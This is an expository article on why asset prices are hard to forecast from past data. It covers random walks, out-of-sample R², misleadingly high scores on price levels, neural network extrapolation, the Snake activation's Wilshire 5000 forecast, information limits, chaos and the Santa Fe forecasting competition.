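# Why asset prices are hard to predict from past data

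## Prices, returns and how a forecast is scored

Asset price forecasting means trying to predict what a share, bond, currency or other tradable asset will be worth at a later date. The easiest data to obtain are the asset's own past prices, and people have searched these for patterns since the nineteenth century. Many now use neural networks. Past prices contain very little information about future returns, and much of the work that appears to show otherwise scores forecasts in a way that gives credit for knowing yesterday's price.

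### Prices and returns

The price of an asset is what one unit of it trades for at a given moment. In daily data this usually means the close, the last price of the trading day. The return is the percentage change in the price over a period:

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{P_{t+1} - P_t}{P_t}$$

A share that closes at 50 dollars on Monday and 51 dollars on Tuesday has returned 2%. Returns in stock market studies generally also include dividends, the cash that companies pay to their shareholders. The excess return is the return minus the interest on a safe asset, such as short-term government debt. If a share returns 7% in a year when that debt pays 4%, the excess return is 3%.

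One reason to forecast an asset's return instead of its price is that investors earn the return. A forecast that places tomorrow's price within 1% gives them no basis for trading if it doesn't indicate whether the price will rise or fall. The other reason is that prices can move far outside the range a model was fitted to, as when an index rises from 500 to 5,000 over several decades. Returns from the early and later periods are at least comparable.

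### Random walks and martingales

A random walk is a series whose next step is independent of all earlier steps. For example, a price could rise one dollar each day a coin lands heads and fall one dollar each day it lands tails. Studying the past tosses would not help anyone predict the next one. The Princeton economist Burton Malkiel once had students draw the chart of an imaginary stock in roughly this way. He showed it to a chartist, a person who forecasts from the shapes of past prices, and the chartist wanted to buy the stock immediately.

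A martingale is a series whose expected next value, given what is known now, is its present value. This condition is weaker than requiring each change to be independent of the past. The coin-toss price satisfies it, but so does a price that makes bigger jumps after a turbulent day, as long as the ups and downs still balance on average. Past prices then help predict the size of the next move but not its direction. Finance adopted the martingale largely because of the economist Paul Samuelson, who proved in 1965 that properly anticipated prices behave like one.

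Share prices tend to rise, so they are not quite martingales. Investors want compensation for bearing risk, and the extra average return they receive for it is called the risk premium. The sensible default forecast for a stock market is therefore a small, steady gain. Over a single day that gain is tiny compared with the usual price swings, so "no change" is nearly the same forecast.

In 1863 Jules Regnault, a French stockbroker's assistant, modelled short-term speculation as a random walk, as Jovanovic and Le Gall describe in *Does God practice a random walk?* (2001). His book, the *Calcul des chances et philosophie de la bourse*, is the earliest known publication on the random character of stock prices, according to Jovanovic in *New elements on Jules Regnault's Calcul des chances*. It states that the deviation of a price grows with the square root of time, so a price typically strays twice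 as far over four days as over one. Louis Bachelier used the same model in his doctoral thesis of 1900, where he worked out the process that mathematicians now call Brownian motion, five years before Einstein. The thesis became widely known among economists only after it was translated into English in 1964.

### Signal and noise

Let $y$ be the next return and let $x$ stand for everything the forecaster has to go on, such as the returns of the past month. Then

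$$y = f(x) + e$$

The signal, $f(x)$, is the average next return over all occasions when the inputs equal $x$, which statisticians call the conditional mean. It is the part of the return that someone who knew the true relation could forecast. The noise, $e$, is the rest, and no function of the available inputs can forecast it.

Under squared error, the usual penalty, the signal is also the best possible forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses some other function $g(x)$. The error is $y - g = e + (f - g)$. Square it and take the average:

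$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[e^2] + E[(f-g)^2]$$

The cross term drops out because, for any given inputs, $f - g$ is a fixed number while $e$ averages to zero. The second term is the error from using the wrong function, and it vanishes only if $g$ equals $f$. Part of it is usually estimation error, because a forecaster has to learn $f$ from a finite amount of data. A better model of the same inputs cannot lower the first term.

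Noise in this sense depends on who is forecasting. A surprise rise in interest rates is noise to someone who has only past prices, because the decision is a missing input for everyone outside the committee that voted for it.

If the signal in this equation typically moves by 0.1% a day and the noise by 1%, even a forecaster who knows $f$ exactly will explain only about 1% of the variance of returns. On a chart, the forecast would be an almost flat line running through the jagged line of actual returns.

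### The out-of-sample R²

A model with enough adjustable parts can fit any stretch of history, so the test that counts is on data the model was not fitted to. The standard score for return forecasts comes from Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar{r}_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the forecast for period $t$ from a model fitted only to data through period $t-1$. The benchmark $\bar{r}_t$ is the historical average, the mean of all returns through period $t-1$. The out-of-sample R² is the percentage by which the model's squared error is lower than the benchmark's. A model with half the benchmark's squared error scores 50%.

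Unlike the R² that statistical software reports after fitting a regression, the out-of-sample R² has no lower limit, though it cannot exceed 1 (*The out-of-sample R²*, 2023). It is negative whenever the model does worse than the benchmark, which happens often. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), the ratio of dividends to prices was the only standard predictor of stock market returns with robust predictive power on this measure, and the others scored below zero.

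A score of zero is slightly harder to reach than it looks because, as Campbell and Thompson note, a regression has to estimate an additional coefficient and will get it somewhat wrong. If returns are truly unpredictable, the regression will therefore score below zero on average. Campbell and Thompson also calculate the benchmark, the historical average, from returns going back to 1871, even when the predictor being tested has a much shorter record. This favors the benchmark, but an investor at the time would have had the same long record.

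### How large a score to expect

The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of excess returns. It measures reward per unit of risk. For US stocks since 1871, Campbell and Thompson put it at 0.108 for monthly returns, which means the typical monthly swing is about nine times the average monthly gain. The annual ratio is higher, at 0.374, because over twelve months the average gain grows twelvefold while the typical swing, by Regnault's rule, grows only by a factor of the square root of twelve.

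This ratio gives a sense of how big an R² on returns could reasonably be. Campbell and Thompson consider an investor who cares only about the mean and the variance of a portfolio over one period, and who puts more money into stocks when the forecast is high. Knowing the signal raises that investor's average excess return by the proportion

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \cdot \frac{1+S^2}{S^2}$$

where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio. When both quantities are small this is close to $R^2/S^2$. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio is about 1.2%, so a monthly R² of 0.43%, which is what they find for one measure of company earnings relative to prices, raises the average return by about 36%. Some of that gain is payment for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. Still, a score that would look like failure in most of machine learning is worth real money here.

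By the same formula, a monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average excess return roughly tenfold, so a score that large is suspicious. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with large R² statistics "too profitable to believe", at least over short horizons.

### Why forecasts of price levels look accurate

Papers that forecast the price itself often report an R² of 97% or 99%. Coin flips can show how such high values arise.

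Start a price at 200 dollars and move it one dollar up or down each day on a fair toss, for 1,000 days. The forecast is always that tomorrow's price will equal today's. It is wrong every single day, by exactly one dollar, so its average squared error is 1. The ordinary R² on price levels compares that with the variance of the prices around their own mean, and this variance is large because a random walk wanders. After $i$ tosses the expected squared distance from the start is $i$, which averages about $n/2$ over a walk of $n$ days. The mean of the whole path also strays from the start, with an expected square of about $n/3$. Subtracting one from the other leaves a variance of about $n/6$, here 167. The score is

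$$1 - \frac{1}{167} \approx 99.4\%$$

Individual walks differ, since some wander further than others, but more than half of them will score over 99%.

The same forecast has no skill when it is scored on returns. "Tomorrow equals today" is a forecast of no change, and with a fair coin the historical average change is also close to zero. The forecast and the benchmark therefore make practically the same errors, and the R² is zero. The forecast scored 99.4% on levels because the benchmark there was the average price over all 1,000 days, which was used for every day, even in months when the price was far from it. This benchmark gets worse as the test gets longer. The level score is roughly $1 - 6/n$ over $n$ days, so the same forecast scores 94% over 100 days and 99.94% over 10,000.

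The figure for the US stock market is almost the same as for the coin. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 966 trading days from 2021 to 2025. The correlation between yesterday's close and today's was 0.9973, or about 99.5% when squared. Using yesterday's close as the forecast gave a root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss, of 53.16 index points.

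Sitaula and Opitz then tried to beat the naive forecast with linear regressions and two kinds of recurrent neural network, which read a sequence step by step: plain and LSTM (long short-term memory). The inputs included volatility, interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and several indicators that chartists use. They trained each network design thirty times. No model beat the naive forecast on average. The best plain network scored 53.97 points, the best LSTM 54.06 and the best linear model 54.63. These gaps are small, and when Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten networks, the result was statistically indistinguishable from the naive forecast. The luckiest of 180 runs of the simplest networks scored 52.99, so a paper that reported only that run could have claimed success.

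Sitaula and Opitz blame three habits for inflated results in this literature: picking the best run, leaving out the naive forecast, and smoothing the test prices before measuring the error, so that the model is never tested against the real prices. They estimate that together these habits can reduce the reported error to 34 points when the actual error is about 55.

Charts make the naive forecast look more accurate than it is. Its plot is the true price shifted one day to the right, and at the scale of several years the two lines merge. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that people see the short horizontal gap between the lines, while the error is the vertical gap on a given day. On a steep stretch, the vertical gap can be large even though the lines almost touch.

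Trained networks often produce this same chart. In *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an LSTM forecast General Electric's closing price with an R² of about 97%, but a closer view of the chart showed the forecast lagging behind the price. *Time Series Prediction* (2017) compared LSTMs with the martingale forecast, which is simply the previous price. The martingale's average absolute error was 10.5. Networks of 4, 50 and 200 units had errors of 65.9, 24.9 and 21.4, so the larger ones came closer to the martingale, which needs no training. A small network that used price changes instead of prices came within a thousandth of a point of the martingale's error.

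Comparing trained models only with each other cannot expose the problem. *Cryptocurrency Price Forecasting Using Machine Learning* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) ranked four trained models on how well they predicted the closing price of the cryptocurrency XRP, and the LSTM came first. But the winner of such a ranking may simply be the model that has best learned to repeat the last price. An easy remedy is to include the naive forecast in the comparison and score the forecasts on returns.

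Honest scores for return forecasts are close to zero, and four causes contribute to this. First, knowing the date barely helps a forecaster predict how the next return will differ from the average. Second, most of what moves a price is missing from the forecaster's data when the forecast is made. Third, traders remove the patterns they can see by trading on them until little profit remains. Fourth, there is too little data to learn weak patterns, since even a century of monthly returns is only 1,200 numbers.

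## What a learner can and cannot get from time alone

A simple way to forecast a price is to fit a curve through past prices and their dates, then read off the curve's value at a later date. In the equation $y = f(x) + e$, $y$ is then the price and $x$, the only input, is the date. The date alone is a poor input for predicting prices with any model.

A learner finds the signal by averaging what happened on occasions when the inputs were the same. Many inputs recur. A large company's share price, for example, has fallen by about 1% in a day many times, and a forecaster can look up what came next. But a date such as 14 March 2019 happens only once, so there is nothing to average. The learner has to assume that nearby dates have similar prices, which is reasonable between two known dates but much less useful for forecasting, because the dates to be forecast all come after the last known one.

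Stock and Watson explain in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (1988) that to learn from historical data, economists need past episodes that differ enough for each to add information but are similar enough to combine meaningfully. Formally, this requires in part that the series be stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time. Returns come much closer to being stationary than prices do.

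### What networks do beyond the data

By the universal approximation theorem, a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as its designer likes. It can therefore fit any asset's price from 1995 to 2020 that closely, but the theorem does not cover its predictions for 2021.

Outside the interval, the result depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The ReLU, a very common choice, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one input and one layer of such units computes

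$$f(t) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i t + b_i)$$

Each unit has a single kink, at the date where $w_i t + b_i$ crosses zero. It contributes a sloping line on one side of the kink and nothing on the other. A network with 500 units can bend up to 500 times, enough to trace decades of booms and crashes. After the last kink, the forecast is a straight line. The tanh function, an older choice, flattens toward −1 or 1 for large inputs, so a tanh network's forecast eventually approaches a constant.

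Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, along any direction far from the training data, the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line and the output of a tanh network approaches a constant. This holds for any depth and any number of inputs. The ReLU proof goes layer by layer, showing that if the output of the earlier layers is a straight line far from the data, the output of the next layer is too. The argument also covers activations that behave like ReLU or tanh at large inputs, such as Leaky ReLU and Swish.

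In practice the last kink comes early, although these theorems describe only a limit and would allow it to lie centuries in the future. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, always with an R² above 0.99. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for simple networks under idealized training, the slope approaches its final value at a rate inversely proportional to the distance from the origin. The networks extrapolated well if the true function was linear and the training data covered enough directions, but they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

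A straight line is a reasonable forecast for a stock index. On a logarithmic scale it represents steady growth, which is roughly what the historical average predicts. But the network's line gets its slope and height from whatever fitted the data best near the end of the training period, which may have been a boom. A tanh network would reproduce the naive forecast if it leveled off exactly at the last price, but nothing in the training makes it do so.

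Ziyin and colleagues fitted neural networks to 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. For the twentieth day after the last reading, the ReLU and tanh networks both predicted temperatures above 39 °C.

### Trends and cycles in coin tosses

A straight line fitted to a price that moves at random can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with no trend on time and got an R² of around 0.44, regardless of sample length. Time therefore appeared to explain almost half the variation in series that had no connection with it.

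The length of the sample drops out because the best straight line removes about $n/10$ of the walk's variance of $n/6$, and both grow in proportion to $n$. (Their ratio is 60% and not 44% because the walks that wander furthest dominate these averages, and a line fits those walks best.)

Significance tests do not protect the forecaster, because the conventional ones are strongly biased toward finding a trend where none exists, as Nelson and Kang found. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2008), a survey of the problem, reports that the t-statistic, the number on which the test relies, grows with the square root of the sample size, so with enough data a false trend will look overwhelmingly significant.

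Subtracting a fitted trend line from a random walk leaves something that resembles a cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated that the dominant period of this false cycle is 0.83 of the sample length. It lasts about 21 years in 25 years of data and about 41 years in 50 years of data, whereas the length of a real cycle would not depend on the length of the sample.

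Share prices can show these false cycles even though they are not exact random walks. Lo and MacKinlay, in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (1988), strongly rejected the random walk model for weekly US returns from 1962 to 1985, largely because of the behavior of small companies' shares, but they found no support for a price that keeps returning to a stable level or trend. In Nelson and Kang's simulations, correlation between successive changes had little effect on the false cycles.

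Pollock, in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, objects to applying the result to whole economies. Production reaches the limits of capacity and rebounds from them, so a cycle that remains after detrending national consumption may well be genuine. The objection is fair for output but weaker for share prices, because investors who expect a rebound can buy before it comes.

There is also a more general reason why functions of time fit random walks so well. Phillips (1998), in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*, showed that such regressions partly reproduce a valid mathematical description of the walk, as a sum of fixed functions of time with random coefficients. One well-known sum of this kind uses sine waves. For the continuous version of a random walk, starting at zero and running from time 0 to time 1, it is

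$$W(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} Z_k\, \frac{\sin\left((k-\tfrac{1}{2})\pi t\right)}{(k-\tfrac{1}{2})\pi}$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first three waves account, on average, for 93% of the walk's squared distance from its starting point. Anyone who fits three such waves to a random walk will usually get an excellent fit, and in a sense the waves are really there. But chance determines their sizes, and another run of the same process would have different ones.

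Each wave is symmetric around $t = 1$, the end of the data, so extending the waves past that point repeats the past in reverse. If an index had tripled over 25 years, the formula would predict that it loses the entire gain over the next 25, passing through every boom and crash in reverse order. The true continuation is a new series of coin tosses, so the formula has no skill at predicting it, even though it fits the past perfectly.

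### The Wilshire 5000 forecast

Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function, Snake, to let networks continue a cycle beyond the data:

$$\text{Snake}_a(x) = x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax)$$

The Snake activation function adds a wave to a straight line, and $a$ sets the wave's frequency. A plain sine also makes waves, but networks that use it are hard to train because the optimizer gets stuck in one of many poor solutions. Snake never decreases, which makes training easier. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any reasonably smooth periodic function at all times, past and future. The proof does not show that training will find the right function.

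They tried Snake on the Wilshire 5000, an index of the whole US stock market. The network took only the date as input and had two layers of 64 units and a single output. They trained it on about 6,300 daily values from January 1995 through January 2020, a cutoff chosen to precede the pandemic's effect on the market, and tested it on February to May 2020. They compared Snake with other activations and with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own recent changes and recent forecast errors.

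| Method | Mean squared error, February to May 2020 |
|---|---|
| Snake network | 0.0089 |
| ReLU network | 0.0113 |
| Swish network | 0.0161 |
| ARIMA (four versions) | 0.0215 to 0.0306 |
| Sine network | 0.0236 |
| Sine and cosine network | 0.0661 |

Snake was the only method that forecast a falling market. Ziyin and colleagues suggested that only Snake had learned the long-term economic cycle, which they put at eight to ten years. When they extended the forecast to 2023, it showed a global recession from May 2020 until around early 2022. They took this as a hint that COVID-19 might not be the only or the major cause of the downturn.

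Instead, the US economy began a new expansion in May 2020, the month the forecast recession was supposed to start. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates US recessions, and its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) states that the recession lasted two months and reached its low point in April 2020. The stock market also rose. Wilshire, the firm behind the index, reported returns of 20.8% for 2020, with a record close on the last day of the year, and 26.7% for 2021, a gain of about 53% over the two years. The index then fell by 19% in 2022, just after the forecast downturn was due to end, according to Wilshire's *2022 performance review*.

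The test could not have shown this, because four months that include a crash amount to one event. Almost any forecast that pointed downward would have scored well. Even so, Snake's typical miss, the square root of the mean squared error, was only 11% smaller than the ReLU network's. Ziyin and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.0002 on both scores, but this comes from repeating the training five times on the same history, so it doesn't measure how the ranking would change in another four months. They also left out the naive forecast, which assumes the price stays where it was just before the test. The 25 years contain about three cycles of eight to ten years, which is very little evidence for a cycle's length, let alone for when the next downturn will start.

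In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) later tested Snake on artificial signals known to be periodic, and it consistently failed to continue them. In one experiment, a single Snake unit had to recover the frequency of a signal made by another single Snake unit. Only a small minority of runs succeeded, even though the starting frequency was within 30% of the correct one. Larger networks often raised the frequency and used the nearly linear part of the function to connect the training points, so they could fit past data closely with the wrong period.

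### How uncertainty grows

A curve fitted to dates also misrepresents risk. If prices scatter around the curve by the same amount at every date, a forecast for five years ahead is as certain as one for tomorrow. Under the same assumption, a price far above the curve should soon fall back to it.

In a random walk neither is true. The price $h$ days ahead is today's price plus $h$ independent steps. The variances of independent steps add up, so if one step has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total has

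$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

Under Regnault's square-root rule, uncertainty about a future price grows with the square root of time. If a share typically moves 1% a day, the uncertainty, ignoring compounding, is 10% after 100 trading days and about 16% after 252, which is roughly a year. After 100 days, the price will be more than 10% from its starting point about one time in three. Better curve fitting cannot narrow this range, because the price moves that produce it have not happened yet.

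The average gain grows faster than the uncertainty but starts much smaller. If the average gain is 0.03% a day, it adds up to 3% after 100 days, while the typical swing over that period is 10%. The two become equal only after about 1,100 trading days, or more than four years. A learner can get this slow drift from time alone, but the historical average already includes it.

### When a date is a good input

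Dates are good predictors when something regular drives the series. Tides follow the motions of the Moon and the Sun, so people can publish tide tables years ahead. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on the weekly average temperature of Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo, from April 2008 onward, again with time as the only input. The ReLU and tanh networks fitted the data poorly and did not extrapolate meaningfully, while Snake continued the yearly cycle with the correct period.

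The seasons are predictable because one January resembles another. If a forecaster replaces the date with the day of the year, a future date falls within the training range because the training data include the same day from every earlier year. The most successful method in Belcak and Wattenhofer's tests similarly trains a population of small networks, each with its own guess $p$ at the period. Each network receives the remainder after dividing the time by $p$, along with a separate linear trend. The search then concentrates on the guesses that fit best.

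A learner can also try to predict share prices from the month or the day of the week. But traders know the date too. If prices reliably rose each January, people would buy in December, which would raise prices earlier and shrink the January rise.

Time has a practical advantage over other inputs because its future values are known. Frees points out in *Chapter 7 Modeling Trends* that forecasting a series two periods ahead from another variable requires that variable's value two periods ahead. Forecasts one period ahead commonly avoid this problem by using lagged values, meaning values from earlier periods, as when today's price is used to forecast tomorrow's.

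Lagged values also describe the present state far better than a date does. If an index could stand at either 4,000 or 8,000 on the same day, depending on its history, a fixed function of the date would give the same forecast in both cases, while a function of the latest price would start from the right level in each. In a random walk, the latest price is the only useful predictor of later prices. Lagged returns also recur, so a model can average over many similar occasions.

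Phillips notes in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that forecasters often use adaptive methods to correct their models, because trends are harder to model than stationary series. Neural networks that forecast from lagged values get a similar correction each time a new price arrives. Models pretrained on many different time series work the same way. Under the conditions of a result known as delay embedding, enough past values can stand in for a system's hidden state.

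In Belcak and Wattenhofer's experiments on periodic signals, a recurrent network that received only the time failed outside the training range. Recurrent networks that received the signal's own past values continued it fairly well, although they gradually lost its shape and timing. They did poorly when recent values did not reliably indicate what came next, which is also true of asset returns.

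## Why missing inputs put a floor under forecast error

Recent returns are better inputs than a date, but they leave out most of what will move the next price. The missing information sets a minimum average squared error that no model can get below without more information.

### The least possible error

The best forecast, the signal, is the average of the returns $y$ that follow the inputs $x$. Returns still vary around that average, with conditional variance $\text{Var}(y \mid x)$. The average of this variance over all possible inputs is the floor under the forecast's mean squared error.

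The law of total variance relates the floor to the overall variance of returns:

$$\text{Var}(y) = E[\text{Var}(y \mid x)] + \text{Var}(E[y \mid x])$$

The first term on the right is the floor. It equals $E[e^2]$, the average squared noise in $y = f(x) + e$. The other term is the variance of the signal, so the best possible R² is the signal's share of the total:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(E[y \mid x])}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

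This limit applies to neural networks as much as to linear models. In *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*, Wan (1994) uses the same decomposition to justify training networks on squared error, and warns that training may not reach the optimum.

An additional input can't raise the floor, though with limited data it may make the forecasts worse by adding estimation error. It can lower the floor only if it contains new information. A moving average, or any other chart indicator calculated only from past prices, adds no information for a forecaster who already has those prices. At most, it makes the signal easier to learn.

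Financial forecasting models use incomplete information, as Drossu and Obradovic point out in *An Analysis of the INFFC Cotton Futures Time Series*, and the factors a model omits act as noise. This noise depends on who is forecasting, so the floor under forecast error does too.

### A worked example

Suppose the return is $y = x + u$, where $x$ and $u$ are independent with mean zero, $x$ has variance 1, and $u$ has variance 99. If a forecaster observes only $x$, the best forecast is $x$, and the mean squared error cannot fall below 99. Since the return's total variance is 100, the highest possible R² is 1%. Observing $x$ reduces the root-mean-square error from 10 to 9.95.

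Suppose a data vendor starts selling $z$, a piece of $u$ with variance 9 that is independent of the rest. The best forecast becomes $x + z$, the floor drops to 90 and the best R² rises to 10%. A better model of $x$ would not have reduced the error, because the first forecast was already the best possible from $x$.

Measurement error lowers the best R² a forecaster can achieve. Suppose the forecaster sees $w = x + m$ instead of $x$, where $m$ is an independent error with variance 1, the same as $x$. For example, $x$ might be the mood of investors and $w$ a rough estimate of it from newspaper headlines. Half the variation in $w$ is then error. If the variables are normally distributed, the best forecast is $w/2$, which has a variance of only 0.5, so the best R² falls from 1% to 0.5%. With a million observations, the forecaster could estimate the coefficient of one half very precisely, but the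 R² would still be 0.5%.

For normally distributed variables, the R² also determines how often the best forecast gets the direction right:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}$$

| What the forecaster observes | Least possible squared error | Best R² | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0% | 50.0% |
| $x$ with measurement error | 99.5 | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| $x$ | 99 | 1% | 53.2% |
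| $x$ and $z$ | 90 | 10% | 60.2% |

### What is missing

Some missing inputs are facts that already exist but are not in the forecaster's data. For example, a pension fund may have decided on Monday to sell two million shares over the following week. The fund and its broker know this, but a forecaster with only past prices does not. A company's managers also know how the quarter is going weeks before they publish the results. Better data can lower this part of the floor. Order-book data, which show the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price, lower it over very short horizons.

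News is different, because nobody has it yet. Consider a small drug company whose shares will be worth 100 dollars if its drug passes a trial and 50 dollars if it fails. Everyone agrees that the chance of success is 60%. Ignoring interest and the risk premium, the shares should trade at

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 50 = 80 \text{ dollars}$$

The return will be either +25% or −37.5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is zero, so a forecaster who knows the odds exactly will forecast no change and typically miss by about 31%. More data about the company's past share prices would not reduce this error, but a leak of the trial results would.

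A third difficulty is that some inputs that explain a price move become known only when the move happens. Airline shares often fall when oil becomes more expensive, because airlines buy a lot of fuel. A regression of airline returns on the same day's change in the oil price may therefore fit quite well. But to forecast tomorrow's airline returns with it, one would need tomorrow's change in the oil price, which is about as hard to forecast because oil is also a traded asset.

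R² can fall sharply when a forecaster has to predict an input instead of observing it. Suppose that same-day changes in oil explain 50% of the variance of a share's return, and that a forecaster can explain 1% of the variance of the next change in oil. If the rest of the share's return is unpredictable, the best R² for the share is 50% of 1%, or 0.5%. This is one reason commentators can convincingly explain yesterday's market but still be unable to predict today's.

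### When past values can replace hidden ones

Sometimes a forecaster can recover a missing input from the history of the series itself. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is moving, so two different positions could come next. A second photograph, taken a moment earlier, settles the question. For small swings without friction, the last two positions determine the next one exactly:

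$$y_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\, y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Here $\omega$ is the angle by which the swing advances through its cycle between photographs. The formula omits the pendulum's speed because two positions contain the same information. Using two past readings instead of one removes the floor under the forecast error.

The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this in 1981. Suppose that $D$ numbers fully describe the state of a system, that fixed, smooth rules determine how the state changes, and that an observer records a single quantity at regular intervals. Then, for almost any choice of that quantity, $2D + 1$ successive readings are enough to identify the state. The next reading is therefore a fixed function of the previous ones, and a forecaster can try to learn this function without observing the hidden variables.

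*Linear and Nonlinear Time Series*, a draft textbook chapter, illustrates the theorem with the Lorenz equations, which use three variables to describe the motion of a heated fluid. Plotting one variable against its own value a moment earlier gives a stretched copy of the path that all three trace out. This works only if the recorded quantity depends on at least part of the state and the rest of the state influences that part. If there is no noise, adding more past readings provides no new information once there are enough.

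The theorem has rare exceptions, such as measuring a sine wave exactly once per cycle, which gives the same reading every time. A slight change in the timing removes the problem. Share prices have short records, and their behavior changes over time. According to *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series*, these are the two problems that cause difficulties in practice.

The original theorem also assumes that nothing outside the system disturbs it. Later work extended the theorem to systems with outside inputs, but the forecaster then needs a record of those inputs as well as the series. For a share price, that record would have to include the news and orders that moved the price.

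### Chaos and noise

Even if the rules are fixed and the forecaster knows them, small errors in measuring the present state can grow quickly. Mathematicians call a deterministic system with this property chaotic. A standard example is the logistic map, which calculates each value from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Suppose each value in a series is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.3, the series continues 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09. It looks random, and the correlation between successive values is zero over the long run. A linear regression of each value on the last would therefore have an R² of about zero, even though the formula forecasts the next value perfectly. So a lack of linear correlation in stock returns does not by itself prove that they are unpredictable.

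To see why errors grow, write $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi\theta)$. One step of the map then simply doubles the angle $\theta$, and any error in the angle doubles with it. Errors in $x$ itself grow by different amounts at different points, but they also double on average. After $n$ steps, an initial error of one in a million has grown to roughly

$$10^{-6} \times 2^n$$

The forecast error is about 0.001 after 10 steps and about 1 after 20, which is as large as the whole range of the series, so the forecast is useful for only about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would add only 10 steps, and forecasting 100 steps ahead would require knowing it to about 30 decimal places.

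In a chaotic system, good measurements make the next few forecasts very accurate, and the errors become large only later. In a series with noise, meaning a new random influence at every step, the error is already large at the first step. Measuring the present more precisely hardly helps, because past readings contain no information about an influence that hasn't happened yet, even if they contain traces of every earlier one.

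The physicist Doyne Farmer, who has worked on both chaos and financial forecasting, describes the limits to prediction in similar terms. According to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Limits to prediction in economics and elsewhere*, he names two limits, chaos and ignorance, and uses "noise" interchangeably with "ignorance". Discover's *Chaos Hits Wall Street* reports his view that calling a market random just means that we can't predict it. This is right as a definition, but it doesn't mean that a cleverer forecaster could remove the randomness, because some inputs, like the trial result in the drug example, are unavailable to everyone.

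Many hidden variables can make the method fail even without outside noise. *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series* compares the thermal noise in an electrical resistor with the sum of 12 electrical oscillators whose frequencies share no common cycle. The oscillators are entirely regular, but plotting each reading against an earlier one gives the same kind of shapeless cloud for both series. The oscillators' regularity becomes visible only in 12 dimensions.

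Learning a function in so many dimensions takes an enormous amount of data, because the forecaster needs past occasions when all the relevant variables were similar to their current values. A crude rule is that just measuring the dimension of a $D$-dimensional system takes about $10^D$ readings. A century of daily returns is roughly 25,000 numbers, enough by this rule for about four dimensions. *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series* puts the limit at roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, even with ten million readings from an ideal system that never changes. A stock market has thousands of large participants, each with their own holdings, plans and beliefs.

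### The Santa Fe competition

In 1991 and 1992, Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend ran a forecasting competition through the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, where researchers could try their methods on both kinds of series. New techniques such as neural networks and delay embedding looked promising, but their results were unreliable and hard to compare with those of established methods (Gershenfeld and Weigend, 1993). The organizers therefore gave everyone the same data.

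The six series were the intensity of a laser, measurements from a patient with sleep apnea, a currency exchange rate, a computer-generated series, the brightness of a star and an unfinished fugue by Bach. The organizers published the first part of each series and withheld the last part to score the forecasts, according to a lecture on the education site Complexity Explorer.

For the laser, competitors received 1,000 readings and had to forecast the next 100. The intensity rose and fell in pulses that gradually grew stronger, then suddenly collapsed and built up again. Wan won this part with a neural network that forecast each reading from earlier ones, using its own forecasts as inputs when it had to forecast further ahead. The error was 0.0273, on a scale where forecasting the average of the test period would score 1, so the R² was about 97%.

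This score shows skill, unlike an R² of 97% on daily share prices. The competitors submitted their forecasts before seeing any of the 100 readings, so they could not succeed by repeating the previous reading each time.

The score somewhat overstates the network's accuracy. Wan submitted only its first 75 forecasts and filled in the last 25 with a similar stretch from the training data, because the network's output eventually became noisy. Using the network for all 100 steps would have doubled the error to 0.0551. When Wan later started the same network at four other points in the series, the errors ranged from 0.023 to 0.487. The network also had 1,105 adjustable numbers, more than the number of readings used to fit them, and Wan acknowledged that this would probably alarm a statistician.

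Another competitor, Tim Sauer, used delay embedding and fitted simple models to small regions of the reconstructed space. The neural network was more accurate at first, according to Complexity Explorer, but only Sauer's forecast kept the laser's pattern of bursts and collapses over a longer stretch.

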